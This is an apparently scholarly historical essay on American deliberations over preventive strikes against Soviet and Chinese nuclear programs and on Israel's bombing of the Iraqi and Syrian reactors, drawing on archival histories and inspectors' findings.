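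Truman's private thoughts were less consistent than these rebukes suggest. In his diary, he considered ending the Korean War by sending Stalin a nuclear ultimatum. He also warned publicly that the fighting might spread into a general war. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom RAND cites on this point, suggests the warnings may have been a bluff or a response to Republican critics who wanted a tougher line.

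By the summer of 1953 the United States had about 1,000 atomic bombs. The Soviets had perhaps 50 the year before, and their bombers had short range. The objection that America had too few bombs was now much weaker, and officials discussed preventive war more systematically than they had during the American nuclear monopoly. President Eisenhower, who took office that January, set up Project Solarium, in which three teams argued for different strategies toward Moscow. Its steering committee suggested a fourth, which was to give Moscow two years to come to terms or face the prospect of general war. Eisenhower's advisers rejected it at once.

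In August the Soviets tested a thermonuclear device. On 8 September Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the United States would have to be ready at every moment to inflict greater losses on the Soviets than they could inflict on it. He feared that the cost of doing this indefinitely would lead to war or to some form of dictatorship at home. Americans might then have to ask, he wrote, whether "our duty to future generations did not require us to initiate war" at the best available moment.

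Eisenhower worried about the cost of deterring a rival year after year, which differs from the usual fear of a rising rival. His argument is close to Powell's point that a state may fight because deterrence has become more expensive than war.

Eisenhower returned to the question of preventive war several times. In December 1953 Winston Churchill wondered aloud whether the allies should act before Moscow had as many bombs as the United States, and Eisenhower replied that logically the idea perhaps deserved consideration. In May 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs briefed him on a paper that proposed "deliberately precipitating war" before the Soviets had enough hydrogen bombs to threaten American territory. He was noncommittal. A month later, when Dulles worried that the alliances might break up, Eisenhower asked whether the country should prepare to fight the Soviet Union, and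 added that he had never raised this question facetiously.

On 6 January 1955 Eisenhower approved a statement of basic policy under which the United States and its allies "must reject the concept of preventive war". He chose to rely on alliances and the threat of massive retaliation instead. The documents do not give a single decisive reason for this choice, but by then an attack would have meant accepting some Soviet nuclear retaliation.

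Eisenhower kept preemption available but doubted he could use it. After a briefing in January 1956, he wrote in his diary that even with a month's warning of a Soviet attack, the United States could avoid catastrophic losses only by striking first. He thought this would violate American traditions, and it seemed impossible to him because Congress would have to meet in secret and vote for war.

American officials discussed preventive war most seriously between 1950 and 1954, after the Soviet test, whereas in Bas and Coe's model the danger of preventive war ends once the rival has the bomb. The Soviet Union had only a few bombs and no reliable way to deliver them to America, so most of the shift in power was still to come, and officials could foresee it.

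### Kennedy's search for a way to stop China

China was a more tempting target than the Soviet Union. It was much weaker, it could not strike the United States, and its program seemed to depend on a few sites. Officials could therefore imagine destroying the program without fighting a world war.

American pressure had helped start China's nuclear program. Mao Zedong ordered a full-scale effort in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan. He told the Politburo the next year that "if we don't want to be bullied, we have to have this thing", as Burr (2014) recounts in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*.

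*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) is the fullest history of the American response to China's nuclear program. According to one adviser, President Kennedy thought a Chinese test would probably be the most significant and worst event of the 1960s. In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, told the director of the CIA that the president considered a nuclear China "intolerable". Officials expected China's neighbors to lose confidence in American protection and drift toward Beijing, and India, and perhaps Japan, to want bombs as well. Few expected China to attack the United States.

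One official suggested helping India test a nuclear device before China, so that the first Asian country to do so would be noncommunist. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, rejected the idea as "a jungle path from which I see no exit".

In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs sent the Pentagon's civilian leaders a survey of ways to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests. Nitze, by then an assistant secretary of defense, had asked for it. The options ranged from diplomacy and propaganda through sabotage, a naval blockade and conventional air raids to a tactical nuclear strike on a selected target. One idea was for South Korea to invade North Korea to put pressure on China's border. In the covering memorandum, General Curtis LeMay wrote that open force was unrealistic, because China might sign a treaty under duress and then break it, and because an American attack could lead to retaliation and a wider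 war. But he thought China might give way quickly if the Soviets helped the United States or consented to its actions.

Kennedy's advisers therefore approached the Soviet government, which was quarreling openly with China and had already stopped helping the Chinese program. In May Bundy proposed a private exchange of views to Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. Dobrynin would not discuss China and complained about a planned NATO missile force that would give West Germany a share in nuclear decisions. Kennedy was willing to consider trading that force away, but Rusk objected that too many allies had a stake in it. At a White House meeting on 21 June, William Foster, the head of the arms control agency, remarked that the United States and the Soviet Union together could deal with China, if necessary with "an accidental drop" on its nuclear sites.

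In July Averell Harriman, a veteran diplomat, flew to Moscow to negotiate a test ban. Kennedy instructed him to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would take action against the Chinese program or accept American action. Khrushchev would do neither. He predicted that a bomb would make China more restrained, saying that those without nuclear weapons shouted loudest. He had other reasons to refuse. A Chinese delegation had just broken off bitter talks with his government, and plotting with Washington against a fellow communist state would have badly damaged him if word had leaked. Harriman came home with the test ban treaty but no agreement on China.

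The Pentagon went on planning without the Soviets. On 31 July William Bundy, a defense official and McGeorge's brother, asked the Joint Chiefs to plan a conventional air attack that would delay China's program as much as possible. The plan they finished in December needed so many sorties that they proposed looking at a nuclear attack on the same sites.

In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president and the head of its security services, came to Washington to offer commandos for raids on China's nuclear sites and to ask for transport and technical help. McGeorge Bundy expressed strong interest but wanted careful study. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far inland as the nuclear site at Baotou without Chinese forces shooting them down. He had approved the failed landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, and he did not want another operation based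 on wishful thinking. The CIA and Chiang set up a joint group to study raids. That autumn a Taiwanese U-2 spy plane with an infrared camera tried and failed to fly over Baotou. The flight was meant to show whether the suspected reactor there was running and therefore too dangerous to bomb, a problem Israel later faced with Iraq's Osirak reactor.

### Robert Johnson's two studies

While the military planned, Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, concluded that a Chinese bomb would not "alter the real relations of power among the major states", because the United States could destroy China and China could not reach the United States. In his study, which circulated widely in October 1963, he argued that Chinese leaders wanted a bomb mainly to deter an attack on their own territory and would be very unlikely to use it first unless already under serious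 attack. But he expected them to seek political advantage from it, and he recommended reassuring neighboring countries and keeping enough conventional forces in Asia to respond to small provocations.

In the bargaining model's terms, Johnson was disputing the size of the power shift. Robert Komer of the National Security Council staff concluded from this argument, and told Bundy, that there was less reason to attack China if it was going to stay cautious.

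Johnson finished his second study in April 1964. He worked on it with CIA and Pentagon officials and considered four methods of attack.

| Method | Johnson's assessment |
|---|---|
| Open American air attack with conventional weapons | Too many sorties needed to destroy the targets completely |
| Air attack by Taiwan | Beyond Taiwan's capabilities, and Washington could not convincingly hide its help |
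| Sabotage by agents inside China | No suitable agents available |
| Airdrop of a 100-man sabotage team from Taiwan | Great damage possible, but not complete destruction |

Johnson thought even a successful attack would probably delay the program by only four or five years, because China would rebuild, probably underground and behind stronger air defenses. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He gave considerable weight to the political risks. Critics could portray an unprovoked attack as an attempt to keep nonwhite countries militarily inferior, and Burr quotes him asking how the world would view a "half-finished U.S. effort" if China then tested a bomb anyway. Johnson acknowledged that destroying the program would have one real benefit, removing India's most immediate reason to build a bomb, and possibly Japan's. On balance, he wanted to reserve the option in case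 China openly attacked one of its neighbors.

Johnson warned that American intelligence might not have found every important site, and the gap in its knowledge was larger than he knew. Estimates of when China would test a bomb had varied for years. According to *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001), air force planners thought in early 1961 that China might test by the end of that year, two years earlier than the CIA forecast. But almost everyone expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, as the first bombs of the other nuclear states had. When aerial photographs showed a heavily guarded complex at Baotou, analysts concluded that it contained a plutonium reactor. They knew about a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou but thought it too small and too far behind schedule to matter soon.

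The American assessments of Baotou and Lanzhou were both wrong. Baotou prepared uranium, and China's first bomb used enriched uranium. Johnson called Lanzhou "incomplete and possibly incompleteable", but it had produced its first weapons-grade uranium in January 1964, three months before he finished his study. He thought a team from Taiwan could conceivably destroy Baotou, but that hitting Lanzhou at nearly the same time would be much harder. A raid on Baotou alone would have left Lanzhou, the source of the enriched uranium for China's first bomb, untouched. Washington might have believed the raid had succeeded, only for China to test on schedule.

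The analysts misjudged the timing as well. On 19 August 1964 Chinese workers assembled the first test device. A week later the intelligence agencies estimated that a test was unlikely before the end of the year. On 15 October, the day before the test, a CIA official reported that one could come at any time and would probably take place within six to eight months.

### The decision of September 1964

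Lyndon Johnson, who became president after Kennedy's assassination in November 1963, may never have read either study, though Rusk sent him a short summary of their conclusions. McGeorge Bundy stayed on as national security adviser and remained attracted to using force. He complained in April that a paper based on Robert Johnson's work "defused the issue too much".

In early September 1964 William Bundy, now at the State Department, suggested that Rusk might hint in a speech at preventive action. Robert Johnson objected that a warning would help the Chinese foil an attack and give them an excuse for building the bomb. His objection exposes a difficulty in Debs and Monteiro's theory that the threat of attack persuades a state to give up its program. The state has to know about the threat, but a government planning a surprise raid has good reason to keep quiet. Washington came closest to telling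 Beijing in 1963, when the columnist Stewart Alsop wrote that Kennedy's inner circle had agreed in principle to stop China by any means necessary.

On 15 September Rusk, Bundy, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and CIA Director John McCone agreed it was better to let China test than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". If other fighting broke out with China, they might reconsider. They also wanted to ask the Soviets once more about a joint warning or even joint military action. The president approved all of this the same day. Ten days later Dobrynin told Bundy that Chinese weapons had no importance against the Soviet Union or the United States.

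Burr and Richelson give several reasons for Johnson's caution but do not claim to know how much each one mattered. He was running for re-election as the candidate of peace, wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam, and had no Soviet partner. The State Department had also given him reasons to think a Chinese bomb would be tolerable. When Richard Helms, the head of CIA covert operations, brought up an attack on the Chinese sites that September, White House staff told him to keep his mouth shut.

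Proposals for strikes continued after the test. Taiwan's president demanded strikes before China could put its bombs on aircraft or missiles. In November McNamara told the Joint Chiefs that the Chinese program was a greater long-term threat than North Vietnam and would be worth attacking if the United States began heavily bombing North Vietnam. George Rathjens, an arms control official, argued that Robert Johnson had understated the danger, because losing two or three major cities would hurt the United States far more than it would hurt China. In the spring of 1965 Nitze, by then navy secretary, and other navy officials proposed sinking China's first missile submarine on its maiden voyage. China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s.

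### How serious was Kennedy?

Historians disagree about what Kennedy would have done. Gordon Chang published the first documentary evidence in 1988 and portrayed Kennedy as eager to act. McGeorge Bundy replied the same year that there had been only "talk, not serious planning or real intent". Burr and Richelson largely side with Chang. They show that Bundy himself had passed on Kennedy's instructions, sounded out the Soviets and discussed raids with Chiang.

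Bundy's denial of serious planning is hard to accept, because Kennedy's officials asked for an air plan, sent out reconnaissance flights and set up a group with Taiwan. His denial of real intent may still be right. Kennedy raised objections when Chiang proposed a specific operation to him. He never ordered an attack, and he died before the air plan or Robert Johnson's second study was ready. Foster recalled in 1964 that Kennedy used to "think out loud" about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese sites, but a president can talk like this for years without giving an order. Burr and Richelson conclude that nobody will ever know what Kennedy would have chosen.

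A contingency plan also does not settle whether a government intended to attack. Military staffs prepare plans for many wars that their governments do not intend to fight, and leaders sometimes ask for a plan to learn what an option would require. The December 1963 air plan may have made an attack less likely by showing how many sorties it would take.

The most useful records were unavailable when Burr wrote in 2014. The military's strike plans had not surfaced, a rough transcript of the meeting about the "accidental drop" was still secret, and little was known about the joint planning group with Taiwan. If Rusk met Dobrynin about China in September 1964, no American record of it has survived. Archivists have released far more of the State Department's analysis than of the operational planning, so the available record probably makes the government look more cautious, and more dependent on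 Robert Johnson's arguments, than it was.

### Moscow's soundings in 1969

Dobrynin had dismissed the Chinese bomb, but five years later, in August 1969, the Soviets threatened to attack China's nuclear facilities. Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting along their border at the time. A Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react to such an attack.

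The Nixon administration did not publicly encourage a Soviet strike. Elliot Richardson, the under secretary of state, said in a speech on 5 September that Washington did not want to exploit the Sino-Soviet quarrel but would be deeply concerned if it grew into a major breach of the peace. Nixon's private view is less clear. Burr and Richelson cite the journalist Patrick Tyler's argument that Nixon seriously considered tacit support for a strike, and they leave open whether Moscow ever intended one.

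In 1963 Kennedy sought Soviet consent and partnership for a possible attack on China's nuclear program, and Khrushchev refused. In 1969 the Soviet Union was considering an attack and sought American consent, which it didn't get. Neither country attacked. By 1969 Nixon also had a competing aim, better relations with China, which he believed its growing nuclear strength called for. Soviet hostility gave Beijing a reason to want better relations too.

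### What the forecasters got right

NSC 68 correctly predicted that the Soviet arsenal would grow quickly and that Moscow's allies would test Western resolve in limited wars. North Korea invaded the South about two months after the paper was finished, although this does not prove that the Soviet bomb caused the invasion. Its most serious warning, that two large arsenals would tempt one side into a surprise attack, did not come true. Nor did Eisenhower's fear that endless deterrence would end in war or dictatorship. The Soviet system eventually changed from within, as hoped in NSC 68, but this took some forty years.

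A peaceful outcome does not show that the risk was small. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy's advisers seriously considered an air strike on Soviet missiles when both sides had nuclear weapons. The advocates of preventive war were wrong to think that a later war was almost certain, but they may have been right to think it quite likely.

The less alarmed forecasts about China proved more accurate. Analysts at the RAND Corporation had predicted in 1962 that China would remain cautious and rational, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. On the day of its first nuclear test, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It later fought limited wars, including the border clashes of 1969 and an invasion of Vietnam in 1979, but it did not use its nuclear weapons as cover for a campaign of conquest. Far fewer countries acquired nuclear weapons than officials had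 feared. India tested a device in 1974, but Japan never built one.

The Pentagon's Office of International Security Affairs made the gloomiest forecast nine days before the test. It expected China to be able to destroy New York, Chicago and other cities by 1975. It thought that by 1980 Americans would have to reckon with 100 million deaths whenever a serious conflict with China threatened. By 1980 the United States and China had exchanged ambassadors and were cooperating against the Soviet Union.

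Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would undoubtedly have done far more harm than good. They are probably right, given how little the planners knew about the sites, but "undoubtedly" goes beyond the evidence, since nobody can know what would have followed an attack. The Pentagon's paper was wrong about how soon the bomb would make China a danger to American cities. Its most accurate prediction was that China was determined to become a world power, mainly by reducing American influence in Asia and the western Pacific.

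## Israel's strikes on the Iraqi and Syrian reactors, and what inspectors and insiders later revealed

Israel had easier targets than the American planners of the 1960s. In Iraq, and later in Syria, the known route to a bomb depended on a single reactor that a few aircraft could destroy. Both raids hit their targets, so debate has since focused on what each reactor could have produced and what each government did after losing it. Inspectors eventually got into both countries, and several of Iraq's nuclear scientists wrote memoirs or gave interviews. Historians therefore know much more about the effects of these two strikes than they can ever know about those the United States only considered.

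### The reactor France sold to Iraq

Iraq signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1969, committing not to build nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections. By 1971 it was considering a bomb because it feared Israel's, as the political scientist Dan Reiter (2005) recounts in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. Iraq asked France for a gas-cooled graphite reactor, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused and instead sold it Osirak, a 70-megawatt research reactor whose core sat in a pool of ordinary water. Saddam Hussein, then vice president, publicly called the purchase "the first actual step" toward an Arab atomic weapon.

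Osirak was a poor first step toward making plutonium, because its fuel was to be 93 percent uranium-235, with very little of the uranium-238 that turns into plutonium. To get a useful amount, Iraqi technicians would have had to put extra uranium in the core or around it, where stray neutrons could reach it, but a reactor of this type has few neutrons to spare.

Estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could have made in this way varied widely. The last column of the table uses the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms per bomb, except in the row for the Congressional Research Service, which gave its estimate in years.

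| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make enough for one bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | 1 year |
| France | 4 kg | 2 years |
| Iraq's own program, late 1979 | 2 kg | 4 years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 8 years |
| Congressional Research Service | not given | 10 to 30 years |

The CIA thought that a full blanket of uranium around the core could raise output to 10 kilograms a year, but that Iraq would find it hard to build one without the French or the IAEA noticing. Iraq's own estimate deserves some weight, since its scientists had no obvious reason to give Saddam a low figure that would disappoint him.

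A quicker method was to put the reactor's fresh fuel straight into a bomb. France delivered about 12 kilograms of this fuel in 1980. According to the Wikipedia article *Operation Opera*, the contract reportedly allowed no more than 24 kilograms in Iraq at once. Those 24 kilograms would have contained about 22 kilograms of uranium-235, a little less than the IAEA's threshold of 25 kilograms. France had developed a substitute fuel, Caramel, which contained only 7 percent uranium-235, too little for a bomb. Iraq rejected it, and France gave way, largely because Caramel was not yet on the market.

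### Sabotage, diplomacy and Begin's decision

Israel first asked France privately to cancel the sale. When that failed, it leaked warnings to the press to embarrass the French government. On 6 April 1979, explosions hit a warehouse on the French Mediterranean coast where the reactor core was waiting for shipment. Bombers also attacked the offices of French and Italian companies that supplied the program with laboratory equipment, and assassins killed three scientists who worked on Osirak. Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, recounts this history in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* and treats the whole campaign as Israel's. Reiter writes only that Israeli agents may have been behind the murders.

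The campaign did not stop the project. Ramberg thinks the warehouse explosion would have delayed the reactor by years if it had destroyed the core, but the damage was not severe enough.

Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, saw Iraq as the most irresponsible of Israel's enemies after Libya. Iraq had sent hundreds of tanks to fight Israel in 1973 and had sheltered Palestinian guerrillas since. Israel had also deceived outsiders while building its own weapons reactor at Dimona, so its leaders knew how another government could do the same. Comparing Iraq's Osirak reactor to Dimona probably misled them, because Dimona was far better suited to making plutonium.

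On 14 October 1980 Begin asked his security cabinet whether to bomb the Iraqi reactor, which had survived an Iranian air raid on the complex the month before. The opponents included Yigael Yadin, the deputy prime minister, and Yehoshua Saguy, the head of military intelligence, whose service was responsible for judging the threat. They doubted that Iraq could build a bomb and that a raid would succeed, and they predicted serious political damage. According to a later reconstruction by the writer Rodger Claire, Begin ended hours of argument by saying, "There will be no other Holocaust in this century!", and nobody dared to oppose him openly.

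Begin wanted to strike before the reactor started up, because bombing it afterward could release radioactivity. Start-up would come years before Iraq could have had a bomb, so he had to decide on much weaker evidence than the patient attacker in Bas and Coe's model would want.

Eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the Iraqi reactor on 7 June 1981 in less than two minutes. The bombs killed one French technician, and all the pilots returned home. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist whose reliability other insiders dispute, reported some evidence that the French government knew about the attack beforehand, including a guidance transmitter in the wreckage that a Frenchman may have planted.

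The UN Security Council, in Resolution 487, strongly condemned Israel's 1981 raid on the Iraqi reactor as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. In a classified assessment described in The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021), the US State Department's intelligence branch judged that the raid might have done more harm than good, and correctly predicted that Iraq would spend years evading inspectors in pursuit of a weapon.

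Commentators have since described a Begin doctrine, under which Israel will use force if necessary to keep an enemy from getting nuclear weapons. In the Washington Institute's *Silent Strike*, Ehud Olmert, the prime minister who ordered the 2007 strike on Syria, tells the journalist David Makovsky that Israel "cannot tolerate an enemy with militarized nuclear power", whether in Iraq, Syria or Iran. If Debs and Monteiro are right, such a standing threat should discourage some governments from starting a program at all. It did not discourage Syria, which began building a reactor about twenty years after the Osirak strike and tried to hide it.

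### Would Iraq have had a bomb by 1991?

According to Fields's *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, Israel claimed that the raid had set Iraq back by at least a decade. Ehud Barak, a former prime minister, later spoke of as many as fifteen years. Even a shorter delay might have been enough. Kenneth Pollack, who had served on the National Security Council staff, argued that the raid only had to keep Saddam from having a bomb by the 1991 Gulf War, because the war and the inspections after it stopped him for good. Dick Cheney, the American defense secretary during that war, personally thanked the Israeli pilots.

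For Pollack to be right, Iraq would have had to make enough plutonium at Osirak, hide this from the French and the IAEA or expel them, separate the plutonium from the irradiated uranium, and build a working weapon, all within about ten years.

Judged only by how much plutonium Osirak could have produced, the case for the raid is fairly strong. If the reactor had started running in late 1981, Iraq would have had 8 kilograms of plutonium by late 1985 by its own estimate, or by late 1989 by the CIA's. Only the Congressional Research Service's figures put the date around or after the Gulf War. The reactor's poor design, which Reiter emphasizes, therefore does not settle whether the raid was justified.

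Hiding plutonium production would have been much harder. For one bomb, workers would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times. French technicians were always on site and filed daily reports, IAEA inspectors were due every two to four weeks, and cameras would probably have monitored the pool. Making plutonium would also have used up fuel faster than research could explain, and the French, who supplied the fuel, could have stopped providing it.

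Some critics, including Roger Richter, who had worked for the IAEA but not on Iraq, thought Iraq could get around these safeguards. They pointed out that Iraq had kept inspectors away for several months after the Iranian raid in 1980, and that in January 1981 it had imposed a wartime blackout, which would have made cameras useless. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed at the site throughout the months without inspectors, and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

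The protection was temporary, because French staff were to manage the reactor only through 1989. Iraq could have followed the rules until then and started cheating in 1990. But it would have had about a year before the Gulf War, enough to produce 2 kilograms of plutonium by its own estimate.

Iraq could also have thrown everyone out and run the reactor openly for weapons. Imad Khadduri, one of the Iraqi scientists, thought any such attempt would have failed because the supply of fresh fuel was limited. Israel and France would also have known at once, and the Israeli air force could have attacked then, though it wanted to avoid bombing a running reactor.

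Even with enough plutonium, Iraq would still have had to build a working bomb. Plutonium requires the more complex type, in which explosives squeeze the core evenly from all sides. By 1991 Iraqi engineers had not fully worked out how to shape those explosives or how to build the neutron source that starts the chain reaction, even though they had far more people and money than in 1981. Reiter concludes that these problems alone would probably have kept Iraq from having a bomb in time. This part of the argument does not depend on trusting inspectors. Its weakness is that the engineers might have worked faster on the design if they had already had the plutonium.

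Together, the steps make an Iraqi plutonium bomb by 1991 look unlikely, though not impossible. Israeli leaders could not have known most of this in 1981, but they did know about the French technicians and the inspections. Some of Begin's colleagues thought the danger was not urgent.

### The covert program that followed

The Osirak raid is accused of preventing little and, more seriously, of making Saddam try harder to get a bomb. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used new Iraqi sources to trace the program's history and found that the raid had mixed effects. It triggered a covert weapons program "that did not previously exist", but it also pushed Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. A decade later, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

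Accounts differ on how much of a weapons program Iraq had before the raid. Reiter reports that Saddam ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a weapon, but the source is Hamza, whom Saddam's son-in-law called a professional liar. David Albright, a former weapons inspector who had written an article with Hamza, came to think that he exaggerated. Between 1978 and 1981, Saddam told his aides in private that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel. This is hard to reconcile with the account of Richard Wilson, an American physicist who visited the wrecked reactor in 1982 and has described the program before the raid as peaceful.

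Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Iraqi scientists, offers a way to reconcile these accounts. Saddam clearly wanted a bomb, but just before the raid he had not yet set up an effort that could produce one. She describes a program in "drift", without the facilities, organization or political direction that a bomb required. Saddam had also locked up two of his senior scientists.

In September 1981 Saddam brought back the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, who eventually ran the program. He told Jafar that Iraq could not keep Israel at bay without "something to deter them with", and that the goal was now to build a weapon in secret. According to Reiter, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These round numbers come from former insiders and may not cover comparable periods, so they are better evidence of a large expansion than of its exact size.

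Iraq expanded the program in secret. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT, arguing that leaving would confirm everyone's suspicions. IAEA inspectors could keep reporting that Osirak was in ruins while the real work went on elsewhere. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their plants, mask sources of heat, and build walls that would blow away in an attack and leave the structure standing. Iraq also bought centrifuge technology from West Germany and other specialized equipment from Japan and Yugoslavia.

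By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for a thousand. Jafar thought the thousand would be ready in 1993 or 1994 and that Iraq would then have enough enriched uranium for one bomb. Albright estimated that Iraq would have enough for two bombs by 1995 and would be producing enough for three a year by 1997. Osirak could never have supported an arsenal of that size, even by Israel's estimate.

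Jeremy Tamsett, whose defense of the raid Reiter considers the best argued, draws the opposite lesson. He argues that Iraq had no bomb in 1991 because Israel had forced it to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved too difficult. Without the raid, Iraq might have spent the money on secret plutonium reactors. The American investigators who studied Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion partly support him. In a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005), they concluded that the raid and Iraq's failure to replace the reactor "compelled" it to turn to secret enrichment.

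Tamsett's argument depends on Osirak being a good source of plutonium, and he puts its output at 25 kilograms a year, more than three times Israel's own estimate. The secret reactors are also doubtful. Iraq started designing one, Project 182, in 1985, but never got beyond theoretical studies and seems to have abandoned the project in 1988. The engineers had planned to use heat exchangers, pumps and generators from Osirak's ruins, which would not have existed without the raid.

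Tamsett and his critics can both be partly right, since a strike may increase a government's effort and still delay its bomb. In Iraq the effort grew enormously, but the method became slower. Whether the raid brought an Iraqi bomb closer depends on what Saddam would have done without it, once he found that Osirak was no use to him. Reiter acknowledges that he might have started a secret program anyway a few years later. On the available evidence, the raid probably hastened a secret program that was likely to come eventually, and it removed very little real capability. Only comparisons across many countries can show whether strikes usually have this effect.

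Saddam's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 led to the end of Iraq's nuclear weapons program. After the invasion, he tried to make a bomb quickly from the French reactor fuel, but failed. In early 1991 the United States and its allies bombed the nuclear sites they knew about, but missed significant parts of the enrichment program. UN and IAEA inspectors found and dismantled the rest after the war, which they could do because Iraq had lost and had to let them in.

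### The reactor at al-Kibar

Syria's reactor was the type that Iraq had wanted and France had refused to sell. It used graphite and was cooled by gas, like North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, and its fuel was natural uranium, which is nearly all uranium-238. By a common rule of thumb, such a reactor makes a little less than a gram of plutonium per day for each megawatt of heat. At 25 megawatts and 300 days a year, that comes to about 7 kilograms a year, nearly one bomb's worth by the IAEA's measure. Because Syria had not declared the building, no foreign technicians or inspectors would have been watching it.

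Israel learned of the Syrian reactor late. Amos Yadlin, who headed military intelligence at the time, recently rated Israel's knowledge of Syrian nuclear work in 2006 at 5 or 6 out of 100, according to Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026). In early March 2007, agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, broke into the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's atomic energy commission, while he was at an IAEA meeting. They copied the contents of his computer in less than an hour, according to Makovsky's *The Silent Strike* (2012). The files included photographs from inside the reactor building, which helped confirm how closely it resembled Yongbyon.

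The Israelis shared the evidence with Washington that spring. American intelligence agreed that the building was a reactor only months from starting, according to *Bombing the Syrian Reactor* (Abrams, 2013), an account by a White House official who took part in the debate. Both governments therefore had much better information than Israel had in 1981 or Washington had about China's plants in 1964. But nobody had found a plant where Syria could separate the plutonium, and without one the reactor could not have supplied a weapon.

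### Why Bush declined and Olmert did not

Olmert asked President Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush later said he refused because of the risk of blowback. Michael Hayden, then the CIA director, told Ynet that he had feared an American strike would push President Bashar al-Assad into all-out war. The Iraq war also made a strike harder to approve, even though the evidence was much better this time. The United States had invaded Iraq four years earlier over weapons that turned out not to exist. Bruce Riedel, a former CIA officer, argues in Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* (2013) that the intelligence agencies were unwilling to support another major operation that rested mainly on intelligence, and that this constrained Bush.

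Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, proposed taking the matter to the IAEA and demanding immediate inspections and a halt to construction. Bush chose this course. When he told Olmert in July that the United States would go to the United Nations, Olmert replied that he was "surprised and disappointed" and that Israel would act. The Jewish Chronicle's *Assad has no atomic bomb thank Israel* takes this exchange from Abrams's account. Abrams says the Israelis neither asked for nor got "a green or red light".

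Olmert and Bush agreed about the danger but disagreed about how much time they had to deal with it. Yadlin recalls that the Israelis had to work out whether the building really was a military reactor, when it would start, and how Assad would respond if they destroyed it. At one point Israeli intelligence thought the reactor was only about two months from starting. Diplomacy could easily have taken longer, and it would have alerted Assad that the reactor had been discovered. Israel would then have lost any chance of a surprise attack and much of its chance of keeping the attack quiet afterwards.

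Nobody can say whether Rice's plan would have worked. Assad's government obstructed the IAEA's investigation for most of the next seventeen years, which suggests it might not have. But by then the evidence was buried, and his government would have found it harder to stall inspectors with a nearly finished reactor still standing.

### Silence as a way out for Assad

Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on the night of 5 September 2007. Israel did not announce the strike, although it had issued a statement the day after the Osirak raid in 1981. This time Israel wanted to leave Assad what Makovsky calls a "zone of denial". If no one accused him of having lost a secret reactor, he would not have to admit the loss or avenge it. Katz reports in *Book excerpt* that the Americans had agreed to stay quiet if Israel acted, and the officials who knew kept the story from leaking.

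Assad chose not to escalate. Syria quietly protested the violation of its airspace but otherwise said little, according to NTI's *Al-Kibar*. Washington published its evidence in April 2008, more than seven months after the strike. Israel did not formally acknowledge the strike until 2018.

Assad may also have held back because a war with Israel would have been dangerous for Syria whatever the Israelis said in public. Still, he had little to gain from explaining to Syrians and the IAEA what he had been building. Israel's method works only against a program that the target is hiding. The Daily Beast's *The One Where Israel Bombed Syria* therefore argues that it could not be repeated against Iran, whose nuclear program was widely known.

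Silence also did harm, because Syria had cleared and leveled the site by the end of October 2007, while the governments that knew what had stood there were still saying nothing. In its 2011 report, the IAEA regretted that nobody had given it the information in time and that Israel had used force before inspectors could establish the facts.

### What inspectors found in Syria

Inspectors visited the Syrian site once, in June 2008, and then received almost no cooperation. They had to rely on satellite images, soil samples and purchase records. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared.

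Syria said the building was related to missiles, and the IAEA checked this claim against the building's water system. Before the raid, pumps supplied the building with river water and a pipe returned it to the river downstream, as a reactor's cooling system would require. The pumps could have removed 25 megawatts of heat, far more than a missile facility needs. Syria claimed that the pumps supplied a civilian water plant five kilometers away, but it rerouted the pipes to that plant only after the raid.

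The samples contained graphite and particles of processed uranium. Syria said the uranium came from Israel's missiles, but inspectors considered this improbable because of the particles' shape and how they were spread over the site. Syria's atomic energy commission had also been buying large quantities of barite, a mineral that makes concrete better at blocking radiation, and it stopped the deliveries after the raid. Syria said the barite was for hospital radiation rooms, while the shipping papers listed its use as acid filtration. None of this was proof by itself, so the agency wrote "very likely". The IAEA's board found Syria in breach of its obligations that year and reported it to the Security Council.

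When the civil war began in 2011, the IAEA still had no firm information about where the Syrian reactor's fuel was (Carnegie Endowment, 2013). Some analysts wondered whether anyone outside Syria had ever seen it.

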